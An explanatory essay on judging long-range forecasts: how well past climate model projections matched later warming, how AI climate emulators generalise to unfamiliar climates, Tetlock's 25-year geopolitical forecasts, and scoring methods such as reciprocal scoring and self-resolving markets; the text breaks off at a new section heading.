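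A climate model's main conditions are *forcings*, influences that change the balance between the energy the Earth receives from the sun and the energy it loses to space. Extra carbon dioxide has a positive forcing because it traps heat, and sulphate particles from burning coal have a negative one because they reflect sunlight. Scientists measure forcings in watts per square metre (W/m²). They choose a *scenario*, a path for emissions or forcings over the coming decades, and the model calculates the temperatures that would follow.

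Modellers usually run several scenarios, because emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which a climate model does not cover. In 1988 James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections for three scenarios. According to RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, forcing grew exponentially in Scenario A, rose roughly in a straight line in Scenario B and stayed nearly constant after 2000 in Scenario C. Hansen called B the most plausible, so later readers could judge him on one projection instead of on the wide range of outcomes between A and C.

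### Seventeen projections and what happened next

Modellers often check a climate model by back-testing it against past temperatures, which they already know and may have tuned the model to match. A model published in 1975 could not have been tuned to the temperatures of 2000. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues therefore looked for models published between 1970 and 2007 that gave both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they assumed. They found 17 projections with enough later data to judge. They analysed the one from 2007 separately because ten years of measurements were too few.

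For each projection, they compared the projected rate of warming after publication with the rate in five records of measured temperature, up to 2017 or until the projection ended. They counted a match if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 17 projections matched. Four projected too much warming, including Hansen's Scenarios A and B, and three projected too little, including his Scenario C.

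But eight of the 17 projections had assumed forcings that were clearly stronger or weaker than the real ones. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared warming per unit of forcing, and 14 of the 17 matched the measurements. Five of the seven that had missed before now matched, and one that had matched before did not.

They also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 on both comparisons. Correcting the inputs helped some projections and hurt others, so the rise from 10 matches to 14 overstates the improvement. A match can also be weak evidence, because scientists do not know past forcings precisely. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as a match on the second comparison, but its skill score there could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

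Even so, this is a good record. When the first of these projections appeared, scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the recent trend would have wrongly predicted more cooling. The modellers got the direction right, and mostly the size, because they understood how carbon dioxide traps heat and so, in the terms used for gas pipe, were extrapolating with the right mechanism.

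### Hansen's Scenario B

The second comparison uses a quantity called the *implied transient climate response*. The transient climate response (TCR) is how much the world will have warmed by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises gradually. Hausfather and colleagues estimate it from any period of warming:

TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in forcing from human activity over the same period. F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 W/m².

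Scenario B overestimated the warming after 1988 by about 54%, and its forcing rose 27% faster than the real forcing. Suppose, in round numbers, that the world warmed by 0.18°C a decade while forcing rose by 0.40 W/m² a decade. The corresponding figures for Scenario B are then 0.277°C and 0.508 W/m²:

Observed: 3.7 × 0.18 / 0.40 = 1.67°C

Scenario B: 3.7 × 0.277 / 0.508 = 2.02°C

The second result is 21% higher than the first, whatever round numbers are used, because 1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21. Hansen's model therefore responded about a fifth too strongly to forcing. Hausfather and colleagues count this as a match because the uncertainty in the real forcing is large enough to explain the difference.

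Part of the 21% also comes from comparing modelled air temperatures with measured records that use water temperature over the oceans, which warms a little more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this mismatch inflates modelled warming by about 7%, and correcting for it leaves an excess of roughly 13%. On these figures, wrong inputs explain between half and two-thirds of the overshoot. The study's conclusion that the inputs "largely" explain it is fair, but the model itself somewhat overestimated warming.

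The size of the overshoot also depends on when one measures it. RealClimate first compared the projections with measurements in 2007, then again in *30 years after Hansen's testimony* (2018) and most recently in *Model-Observation Comparisons*, updated in January 2026. All three comparisons start in 1984, when the scenarios' assumed inputs begin.

| Comparison published | Scenario B, °C per decade | Measured, °C per decade | Overshoot |
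|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 14% |
| 2018 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 47% |
| 2026 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 26% |

A second NASA record gave 0.24°C in 2007, which would have made the match exact. Even so, 22 years of data were not enough to show whether the model was too sensitive. RealClimate noted that a trend only three-quarters as steep would also have been within the margin of error, because natural variation moves the global average by about 0.1°C from year to year. It therefore takes decades to judge clearly whether a climate model is right, even though the first measurements arrive within a year.

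### Wrong inputs or a wrong model

Howerton and Lessler split the gap between a projection and the outcome into two parts:

observed gap = model error + scenario error

Model error is the difference between the projection and what would have happened if the scenario had come true. Scenario error arises because events did not follow the scenario. Anyone assigning blame needs to know the size of each error, because different people may be responsible for them.

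Scenario B's excess forcing came almost entirely from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer and trap heat. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted CFCs, so it would be unreasonable to count the excess forcing as an error in the climate model.

A 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider gave far too little warming for a different reason. The model left out part of how the atmosphere absorbs and redistributes heat. Schneider could find the mistake by checking the physics, without waiting for temperature measurements. He described it in 1975 and published a much more accurate projection with Thompson in 1981.

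Errors in sensitivity and forcing can also cancel out. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection matched the measured warming well, but its model was too sensitive and its forcing was too low. Several other projections from the 1970s had both faults, because they ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, which made them warm too quickly, and counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. If a model is 30% too sensitive and its forcing is 25% too low, its projected warming is only 2.5% too low. A reviewer who looked only at temperature would rate that model above one with the right physics and a forcing 10% too high. But the second model would be the safer choice for the next 30 years, because the first model's errors may no longer cancel.

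Anyone whose prediction fails can be tempted to blame the inputs. Scientists have to estimate past forcings, and the estimates change. RealClimate put Scenario B's excess forcing at 5% to 10% in 2007 and at 20% to 30% in 2018. The later comparison covered more years and used another definition of forcing, so both figures may be reasonable, but a higher figure attributes more of the error to the inputs and less to the model. Gavin Schmidt, who wrote the 2007 post and co-authored the Hausfather study, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, and he disclosed in that post that Hansen was his boss. The Hausfather team published its data and code, so a critic can repeat the calculation with different forcings, which is a better safeguard than relying on the evaluators to be impartial.

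Critics can misuse scenarios too. According to RealClimate, Pat Michaels told Congress that Hansen's predictions were wrong by 300%, using a graph from which he had erased Scenarios B and C. The policy researcher Roger Pielke Jr. had a more serious objection, which he repeated in the comments under Schmidt's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). He agreed that nobody should fault Hansen for failing to predict emissions, but thought it laughable to call a series of differing projections all correct. He has a point about the word "correct", because a match in these studies means only that the data do not rule a projection out, and this can be true of several different projections at once.

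Correcting for the inputs does not always work either. In Scenario C, forcing stops rising in 2000, but the model keeps warming because its oceans are still responding to the earlier increase. Dividing this warming by a near-zero change in forcing makes the model look too sensitive. The same model passes under Scenarios A and B, so its failure under C is weak evidence of a problem with its physics.

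Howerton and Lessler recommend re-running a model with the conditions that actually occurred, but warn that whoever re-runs it must not use anything learned since the original projection. Those people may have an incentive to break that rule. One remedy is to publish, with the original projection, a simple formula that gives the model's answer for any set of inputs. A pipe supplier could do the same. If its estimate of 50 years assumes stable ground, it could state before the sale how many years each centimetre of settlement would take off. If a pipe broke, the utility could measure the settlement and use the formula to calculate what the supplier should have predicted. At Waterloo, weak plastic and settling soil both contributed to the break, and there was no such formula to separate their effects.

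### Confidence and likelihood

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes uncertainty on two scales. *Confidence* expresses how strong the evidence is and how much experts agree, in five levels from very low to very high. *Likelihood* expresses a probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

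The IPCC's sixth assessment put the likely range for the transient climate response at 1.4°C to 2.2°C, which means there may be as much as a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside that range.

A single probability would hide the difference between the two scales. Someone tossing a fair coin can give a 50% chance of heads with very high confidence. Someone who has never seen a certain plastic might also give it a 50% chance of lasting 50 years, but because they have no idea. More testing could change the estimate for the plastic a lot but would hardly change the one for the coin. An AI system that reports "90% likely to last 50 years" should therefore also report the evidence for that figure, such as thousands of old pipes of the same material or a few months of tests on a new one.

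The IPCC's likelihoods for future warming also depend on the emissions scenario. The scenarios in the fourth assessment had no probabilities attached, and Schmidt wrote in 2007 that they would have been more useful with them. A city planning its flood defences could learn how much warming was likely under a given scenario, but it had to judge for itself how likely that scenario was.

### Models that warm too fast

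From its fourth assessment in 2007, the IPCC based its projections on the average and spread of many models. This is sensible if the models' errors are independent and no model is clearly wrong. By the sixth assessment, neither assumption was safe. Several models can have the same fault because research groups share methods, and some of the newest models were more sensitive to carbon dioxide than was consistent with observations.

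RealClimate screens the newest climate models for its comparisons by leaving out those whose transient climate response falls outside the IPCC's likely range of 1.4°C to 2.2°C. If five models had responses of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.6 and 2.9°C, leaving out the last two would lower the average from 2.18°C to 1.8°C, reducing projected warming by about a sixth. The IPCC used observations to narrow its ranges for global temperature, the heat absorbed by the oceans and sea level, according to *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a benchmark for climate models.

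Screening climate models with observations leaves less independent data for testing them. RealClimate reports that the screened models agree well with measured trends in sea surface temperature. But observations helped set the range used to select those models, so the agreement is partly built in and is weaker evidence than a match by unscreened models.

The recent warming also makes it harder to decide which models to trust. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* finds that older generations of models better match the rate of warming since 1970, while the newest generation better matches the past two decades. It is too early to know whether the recent acceleration will last. If it does, some of the models that now look too sensitive may deserve more weight.

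### What global temperature leaves untested

Hausfather and colleagues tested only projections of global average surface temperature. They chose it because most early models produced it and long, accurate measurements of it exist. Many of the projections came from simple energy balance models, which calculate only how much heat the Earth gains and loses. Such a model can predict global temperature well without simulating rainfall, so its success is no evidence about how much rain will fall on Texas.

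Modern physical models do simulate rainfall, but less reliably. *ClimateBench v2.0* notes that the latest generation improved on most large-scale measures but still differs from observations in regional rainfall. A 2019 review by Eyring and colleagues, quoted in the discussion under Schmidt's post, lists errors that many models share. These models put a band of heavy rain south of the equator in the tropical Pacific where none exists, and they make the Amazon too dry. Averaging more models does not remove an error that most of them share.

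Scientists also cannot yet correct these projections in the way the IPCC corrected global temperature. *ClimateBench v2.0* says that using observations to narrow projections of rainfall, winds and extreme weather remains a challenge. Yet an engineer sizing a storm drain needs these local figures. Even if a model has projected global temperature well, she should not place the same trust in its local rainfall projections.

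### How AI emulators work

A physical climate model divides the air and the ocean into boxes and calculates, step by step, how heat, water and momentum move between them over a century or more of simulated time. Because each run takes a lot of computing, researchers also use *emulators*, neural networks that give similar results much faster.

Some emulators learn from the output of physical models and others from records of past weather. Many predict one step at a time. For example, an emulator may predict the state of the ocean next month from its state this month, then use that prediction as the input for the month after. Small errors in each step can grow over a century. Other emulators replace only one computationally demanding part of a physical model, such as the calculation of clouds.

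Developers of weather models can check each prediction against the weather a few days later. A climate emulator has to work in a climate that does not exist yet, which poses the same difficulty as applying a battery model to a new chemistry.

An AI model can do well on weather forecasts and still be unreliable over longer periods. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes an emulator trained on a reconstruction of past weather. Given measured sea temperatures, it followed the record of air temperature more closely than its predecessor but did worse on the total amount of water in the atmosphere. Its developers found that the spread of its simulations was well calibrated for weather forecasts, but over whole years the true values often fell well outside that spread. They write that the spread needs more work before it can be treated as a measure of climate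 uncertainty. Scoring human forecasters only on questions that resolve quickly creates a similar problem.

### Training on one season and testing on another

*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the seasons to test emulators on an unfamiliar climate without waiting for the climate to change. A network trained only on winters has to extrapolate when it is tested on a summer.

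They first checked whether a change of season was a fair substitute for a change of climate. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict monthly rainfall in each of four regions. Some were trained on the cooler season and tested on the warmer one, and others were trained on 1979 to 1988 and tested on 2019 to 2025. In three of the four regions, the designs that did better after the change of season also did better after the change of climate. The result in the fourth region was unclear.

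The main test used simulated data and seven designs of network that calculate the effects of clouds and other small-scale processes. The researchers trained each design on each of four seasons in four regions, three times over, which gave 336 trained models. They then tested every model on the three seasons it had not seen. Some seasons are simply harder to predict than others, so they calculated a relative error:

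relative error = error of a winter-trained model in summer / error of a summer-trained model in summer

A ratio of 1.2 means that training on the wrong season made the error 20% larger. On average, the ratio rose with the statistical distance between the training season and the test season. This held across regions, seasons and designs, although for some outputs the error did not rise, and occasionally a model trained on the wrong season did better than one trained on the right season.

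Stanley-Clamp and colleagues conclude that no current emulator has learned the physics well enough to generalise beyond its training data. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they tested seven designs that each replace only one part of a climate model. A real emulator would also learn from all four seasons, which would give it a much wider range of training conditions. But the pattern of poor generalisation is consistent enough that a user should ask how far a projected climate lies from the training data.

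They also tried a simple physical formula for radiation at the ground, with only 38 adjustable numbers. It was less accurate than the neural networks in the familiar season but held up much better in the others. A network that handled clear and cloudy skies separately, as the formula does, fell between the two in both respects. Building in some physics helped here, as it did with models of ageing plastic.

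### Training on the past and testing on the future

Researchers can also test an emulator on a later period than the one it was trained on. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on simulations of 1850 to 2014. They tested the networks on 2015 to 2023 and on two scenarios that run to 2100, one with deep cuts in emissions and one with very high emissions. Two of the networks, U-Net and ConvLSTM, have relatively simple designs. The third, ClimaX, is a foundation model that its developers had already trained on a large collection of climate simulations.

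The table shows how much each network's error changed compared with its error on held-out simulated data from 1850 to 2014. It covers EC-Earth3, one of the two physical models in the study. The other model gave smaller changes in the same directions.

| Test | Output | U-Net | ConvLSTM | ClimaX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2023 | Temperature | −2.9% | −3.6% | +4.8% |
| 2015–2023 | Rainfall | +2.3% | +1.9% | +5.2% |
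| Low emissions | Temperature | −3.6% | −4.2% | +4.6% |
| Low emissions | Rainfall | +4.2% | +3.8% | +4.8% |
| High emissions | Temperature | −3.9% | −4.6% | +8.2% |
| High emissions | Rainfall | +7.2% | +6.7% | +8.4% |

The two simpler networks became slightly better at predicting temperature, probably because steady warming is easier to predict than past fluctuations. All three networks became worse at predicting rainfall, especially under the high-emissions scenario. Anyone who judged the two simpler networks by temperature alone would have wrongly concluded that they were reliable for future climates.

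These apparently small changes start from a poor baseline. The networks' error scores were between 0.8 and 1.1 even on the familiar period, while carefully tuned emulators typically score 0.2 to 0.3. An emulator whose error doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 would look very unstable in this table but would still be much more accurate than any of the three networks. ClimaX changed the most but also had the lowest error in every test, so a user choosing among these networks should probably still pick it, but should not expect its advantage to hold as the climate moves further from the past.

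The correct answers in this study came from physical models, so it measured agreement with simulations. ClimaX had also been trained earlier on historical simulations from the same family of models, so not everything in the test was new to it. This contamination, like that of GPT-4's benchmarks, probably made ClimaX look better than it would in a truly new climate.

### An ocean from 6,000 years ago

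Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, tested an ocean emulator on the climate of about 6,000 years ago, when a slightly different orbit changed how much sunlight each part of the Earth received in each season. They trained the emulator on 3,500 months from a physical model's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then gave it the winds, heat and sunlight from the same model's simulation of the earlier period and compared its output with the ocean in that simulation.

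This is a mild test, because at most 0.01% of the temperatures and salinities in any region lay outside the range in the training data, compared with up to 0.7% in a simulation with doubled carbon dioxide. The training data included nearly all the individual values, but not in these combinations.

The model got the broad changes near the surface right. For the new seasonal pattern of surface temperature in the tropical Pacific, its correlation with the correct answer was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match. Below the surface, it found the right pattern but only 66% of the strength. A back-test on the training climate would not have revealed this weakness, because the model reproduced seasonal changes in that climate almost exactly.

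The emulator did worse over the long run. The correlation for the average change in the upper ocean was 0.64 in the tropical Pacific, 0.44 in the Pacific as a whole and 0.03 in the Atlantic. The emulator largely missed the cooling that builds up below the surface over many decades. It was trained to predict a few months at a time, and over a few months such a change is almost too small to detect.

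Subel and Zanna then asked whether the usual test scores could have identified the best version of the emulator. Developers save copies of a network during training and commonly keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training climate. Most of the saved copies had similar errors, between 0.18°C and 0.36°C, but they differed greatly in how well they reproduced the older climate. In the Pacific, copies with larger errors tended to reproduce the older climate better, while in the Atlantic the direction of the relationship varied between training runs. Subel and Zanna give little weight to the direction because copies from the same run are not independent, but they conclude that a lower error did not guarantee a better response.

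Longer training even made the results worse. In the two runs on the pre-industrial climate, the correlation for the Pacific was between 0.44 and 0.70 early in training but later fell to averages of 0.21 and 0.12. In the Atlantic, it fell to about zero. A developer who followed the common rule of keeping the copy with the lowest error would have chosen one of these late, degraded versions. Subel and Zanna avoided them only because they could compare each copy with the correct answer for the pre-industrial climate, which nobody can do for the climate of 2080.

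Correlation can also mislead. It measures whether the warm and cold patches are in the right places, and it stays the same if every change is three times too small. Someone planning for a warmer ocean also needs to know the size of the change. In part of the Southern Ocean, a simple regression with no memory of the ocean's earlier state had a correlation of 0.82, slightly above the emulator's 0.80, but the changes it predicted had only 29% of the correct strength, compared with 87% for the emulator's.

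### Using an emulator for a decision

Agana Navarro and colleagues recommend training emulators on several future scenarios as well as on the past. An emulator trained on both low and high emissions can estimate the effects of emissions levels in between, which is much safer than extrapolating. But the data for those scenarios come from physical models, so the emulator can only be as good as those models.

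*Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a network can underestimate warming if the climate models it was trained on all respond too weakly. The researchers trained a network on several climate models to separate the warming caused by forcings from natural variation, then tested it on a model they had left out. When that model was CanESM5, which warms much faster than the others, the network underestimated the warming from 2005 to 2022 by 0.1°C to 0.3°C. It had no consistent bias for the other models. This error may not matter much in itself, because CanESM5 also warms faster than the real world. But if the real climate turned out to be more sensitive than every model in the training data, the network would underestimate its warming too.

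Suppose a city must choose the size of a storm drain that will last until 2080. It could use an emulator to search thousands of possible futures for the heaviest rain, then pay for physical simulations of the worst few. If the two disagree, the city learns that the emulator is unreliable in the conditions that matter most. If they agree, it has ruled out only one source of error, because the physical model may also be wrong about local rain. The city could allow for that by leaving room for a second drain beside the first.

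## Human forecasts over 25 years and scoring without an answer

Hausfather and colleagues could score old climate projections because the modellers had published exact numbers. People who forecast politics or technology by judgment have rarely done so. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a search for old forecasts of ten years or more that taught the foundation little. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't define "reliable". Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell a confident mistake from a tentative one. Most of the old exercises also lacked a simple forecasting method to compare the results against, so a good record might only mean that the questions were easy.

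### Nuclear weapons and borders, 1988 to 2022

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in a small side project. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

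Tetlock chose events that happen slowly but not too rarely. Who will be US president in 25 years would be too hard to forecast, and whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb would be too easy. Of the countries on his lists, India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 questions about borders ended in a border change.

The study counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic. That gave 15 specialists on nuclear proliferation across the two years and nine on borders. The others were highly educated generalists. The table shows average Brier scores across all three horizons. For comparison, it includes what someone would have scored if they had known in advance how often such changes would occur and given that frequency every time.

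| Topic | Specialists | Others | Overall frequency every time | Rise in error per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.077 | 0.002 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.005 |

On proliferation, the specialists' error was less than half that of the constant forecast, while the other forecasters' error was about a quarter lower than the constant forecast's. On borders, both groups beat the constant forecast by about a quarter, and the small gap between them could easily be due to chance. Error grew 2.5 times faster with the horizon on borders than on proliferation. At those rates, forecasting 25 years ahead instead of five adds 0.04 to the error score on proliferation and 0.10 on borders.

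The proliferation specialists did better mainly because they could tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones. Both groups were well calibrated, but when the specialists gave an event a chance above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others, so the specialists were not simply predicting proliferation more often. In 1997, one forecaster wrote that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea tested a nuclear weapon nine years later. Judging by their forecasts, most of the specialists reasoned in much the same way.

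Tetlock and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent with each other. If the risk stays constant, someone who sees a 10% risk over five years should give 19% for ten years and 41% for 25. Most people who gave 10% or more for five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods, and the proliferation specialists came closest to the correct figures. Consistency, unlike accuracy, can be checked as soon as a forecast is made. A utility can check on the day it receives a report whether a supplier's 5-year and 50-year failure risks are compatible, although a rising failure rate would justify a higher 50-year figure than a constant one.

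### What sceptics and optimists can claim

Optimists used to have only anecdotes, but they can now point to systematic evidence that some people can predict something 25 years ahead, and do it better than other educated people. The specialists did this while spending about a minute on each country.

Sceptics can reply that expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, and that Tetlock deliberately chose topics on which forecasters had a chance. Tetlock and colleagues concede both points and admit that their probability scale was too coarse. It had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 3% had to answer 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

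The statistics also overstate the amount of independent evidence. The main comparison treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate cases, but the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for Pakistan all concern the same event. Only three countries changed status, and two of them did so within weeks of each other, in response to the same rivalry.

The forecasts of nuclear war show how much a good record can depend on luck. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the average risk of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the other forecasters put it at 18%. No country used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the specialists would have had the worse average Brier score on these questions, 0.85 against 0.73. As long as a disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster who gave it the lower probability scores better. Tetlock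 and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for such questions, but even with that score we cannot tell whether the true risk was 11% or 18%.

They suggest that sceptics and optimists place bets before the next study, so that neither side can explain away every result. On a standard scale of effect size, sceptics might expect expertise to have an effect of 0 beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and optimists might expect 0.2, give or take 0.15. The proliferation result was 0.4, which is four standard deviations from the sceptics' figure and 1.3 from the optimists'. The border result was slightly below zero, which fits the sceptics' bet better. These bets are illustrations written after the results were known, so they cannot settle the argument about this study, but bets made in advance could help settle arguments about the next one.

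### How fast error grows in development trials

A study of 47 people and a few dozen countries cannot give a general rate at which predictions get worse. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated such a rate from eight randomised trials of aid programmes, such as cash grants in Uganda and deworming in Kenya. The predictions came from the *surrogate index*, a statistical method that Athey and colleagues developed in 2019 to estimate a programme's long-term effects from its early results.

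The method needs a second dataset, covering people outside the trial whose early and late outcomes are both known. Analysts use it to train a model that predicts the late outcome from the early ones, then apply the model to everyone in the trial. The predicted long-term effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the control group.

Suppose that, outside the trial, people who earn $100 more in year two earn $150 more in year ten. If a training programme raises earnings by $40 in year two, the index predicts a gain of $60 in year ten. This works only if a $40 gain from the programme has the same effect on later earnings as a $40 difference between people outside the trial. If the higher earners outside the trial earned more because they were healthier or better educated, the prediction will be too high. For the same reason, tumour shrinkage can predict which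 patients survive without predicting whether a drug helps them. Combining many early outcomes makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

The eight trials had run long enough for the researchers to compare the predictions with the real effects. Some questions are harder than others, so simply comparing short and long forecasts would confuse the effect of a question's difficulty with the effect of how far ahead the forecast was made. The researchers therefore compared predictions of the same outcome made from different amounts of data. For example, they could predict deworming's effect on income in year ten from two years of data or from six.

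The squared error rose by 0.0009 a year, measured in squared standard deviations of the outcome. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0013 to 0.0031, so the data are consistent with no growth and with growth more than three times as fast as the central estimate. If the error starts at zero, the central estimate implies a typical error of 0.13 standard deviations after 20 years. The upper limit implies 0.25, which is about as much as the programmes' true effects varied (0.23).

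The real growth may well be faster than the central estimate. Researchers tend to follow up trials that looked promising early, and those may be easier to predict. Only one of the eight trials ran for 20 years and one for 12, while the others stopped within nine. The analysis also removed an average underestimate of 0.047 standard deviations, which was possible only because the real results were known. Someone using the index today would not know what correction to make.

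Rethink Priorities also extended the trend over centuries to estimate how long a prediction deserves any weight against a starting assumption of no effect. If error grows linearly, the weight falls to 10% after 561 years. Under two other plausible curves, it takes 68 years or 13,276 years. Twenty years of data are evidently not enough to determine which curve is right. The rates of error growth also can't be compared with Tetlock's, because he measured errors in probabilities and Rethink Priorities measured errors in effect sizes.

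### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Organisers cannot reward forecasters now for being right about 2051, and developers have the same problem when they train AI systems to forecast. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a reward that can be calculated immediately. Organisers recruit people with strong records on short-term questions and divide them into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median forecast.

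A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has to work out what careful research would find, and the easiest way to do that is to do the research herself. If she has no reason to think the others will be biased in a particular direction, her best guess of their median forecast is also her best guess of the truth.

But people can also match each other without doing any work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Once all three give the same answer, whichever it is, anyone who changed theirs alone would lose the prize. Economists call each of these outcomes an *equilibrium*, and the prize does not favour the one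 based on serious modelling.

Karger and colleagues rule out the two lazy outcomes by assuming that Anna always does the serious work, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person in the group will. They also assume that the prize is large enough to justify the effort, and that everyone expects people who do the work to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the work themselves, so 500 million is the only equilibrium left. The argument also holds for a much larger group, and the others don't need to know who the diligent person is.

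These assumptions select the answer that takes the most work, which is also the accurate one only if careful work leads to the truth. If the best available models all predict 500 million and the real number turns out to be two billion, all three still collect the full prize.

A second model in the paper makes this dependence clearer. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about the prize for matching the others, with weight π. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

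forecast = (α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

The model assumes that each person receives an independent and unbiased clue about the truth. Her own clue is then her best guide to both quantities, so she reports it honestly, and a larger prize makes her work harder to get a more precise clue. If all the clues are 30% too low and nobody knows it, the two estimates in the formula still agree and she still reports honestly, but a larger prize makes the clues more precise without correcting the bias.

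### The test with 1,284 participants

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on ten questions, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one, the five most accurate forecasters would each win $100. In another, the $100 prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of *superforecasters*, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the third, the control group, five people drawn at random would each win $100.

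The table gives the median error in each group, in standard deviations from the control group's average. Lower is better. The medians are all below zero because a few very poor forecasters raise the average. The first measure uses only each person's central forecast, and the second also uses the low and high ends of their range.

| Group | People | Central forecast | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
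| Random prize | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prize for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prize for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters, prize for accuracy | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For the central forecast, scoring people on how well they matched the panel worked almost exactly as well as ordinary scoring, and clearly better than no incentive. For the full range, it produced about two-thirds of the improvement that ordinary scoring did, a statistically significant shortfall. Both incentive groups also spent a few minutes longer on the survey than the control group.

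This is good evidence that people will work to match an expert panel, but weaker evidence for reciprocal scoring itself. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that the participants were not predicting a group like their own. They probably expected the superforecasters to be closer to the truth than they were, which gave them a stronger reason to be honest. The superforecasters were also competing on accuracy, which tied the panel's answers to real outcomes. For a 25-year question, those outcomes would not arrive in time. All ten questions also resolved in less than four weeks, when evidence about the answers was plentiful.

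### Surrogate scoring rules and self-resolving markets

Other methods also use people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. *Surrogate scoring rules* treat the forecasts of others as an unreliable witness and correct for the witness's mistakes. (The surrogate here is other people's opinion, not an early measurement.) Suppose a proxy built from other people's answers gives the wrong outcome 20% of the time. If S₁ is the ordinary score when the proxy is right and S₂ is the score for the opposite outcome, the corrected score is

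(0.8 × S₁ − 0.2 × S₂) / 0.6

A forecast of 90% for an event that does happen would earn a Brier score of 0.01. If the proxy correctly indicates that the event happened, the corrected score is −0.257, and if it wrongly indicates that the event didn't, the score is 1.077. The proxy is right 80% of the time and wrong 20%, so the corrected score averages 0.01, the same as the score from the real outcome. The correction depends on knowing the 20% error rate accurately. Organisers can estimate it by comparing people's answers over many questions, but if everyone makes the same mistakes, the proxy will look more reliable than it is.

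*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes using such rules in a US defence programme that collected forecasts of whether the findings of about 3,000 social science papers would hold up when the research was repeated. The programme could afford to repeat only about 250 studies, but being able to check even some forecasts without waiting 25 years is a great advantage. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring still rewards honest forecasts as long as each answer has some chance of being checked, so checking a few at random can be enough.

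*Self-resolving prediction markets* exist mainly in theory. In the design by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome, because the last person has seen the most information. If that forecast is *r*, someone who moved the market from probability *p* to *q* receives

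r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

A forecaster who moves the market from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody earns anything, so the scoring removes the low-effort outcome that troubled Anna, Bob and Charlie. The last few forecasters get a flat fee instead, because someone just before the end could otherwise profit by misleading whoever makes the final forecast.

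Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is then an equilibrium, provided that all participants start with the same beliefs and their pieces of information are independent given the true outcome. Two forecasters who read the same mistaken report violate the second condition. The researchers call for experiments to test whether the market works with real people.

### When forecasters share the same sources

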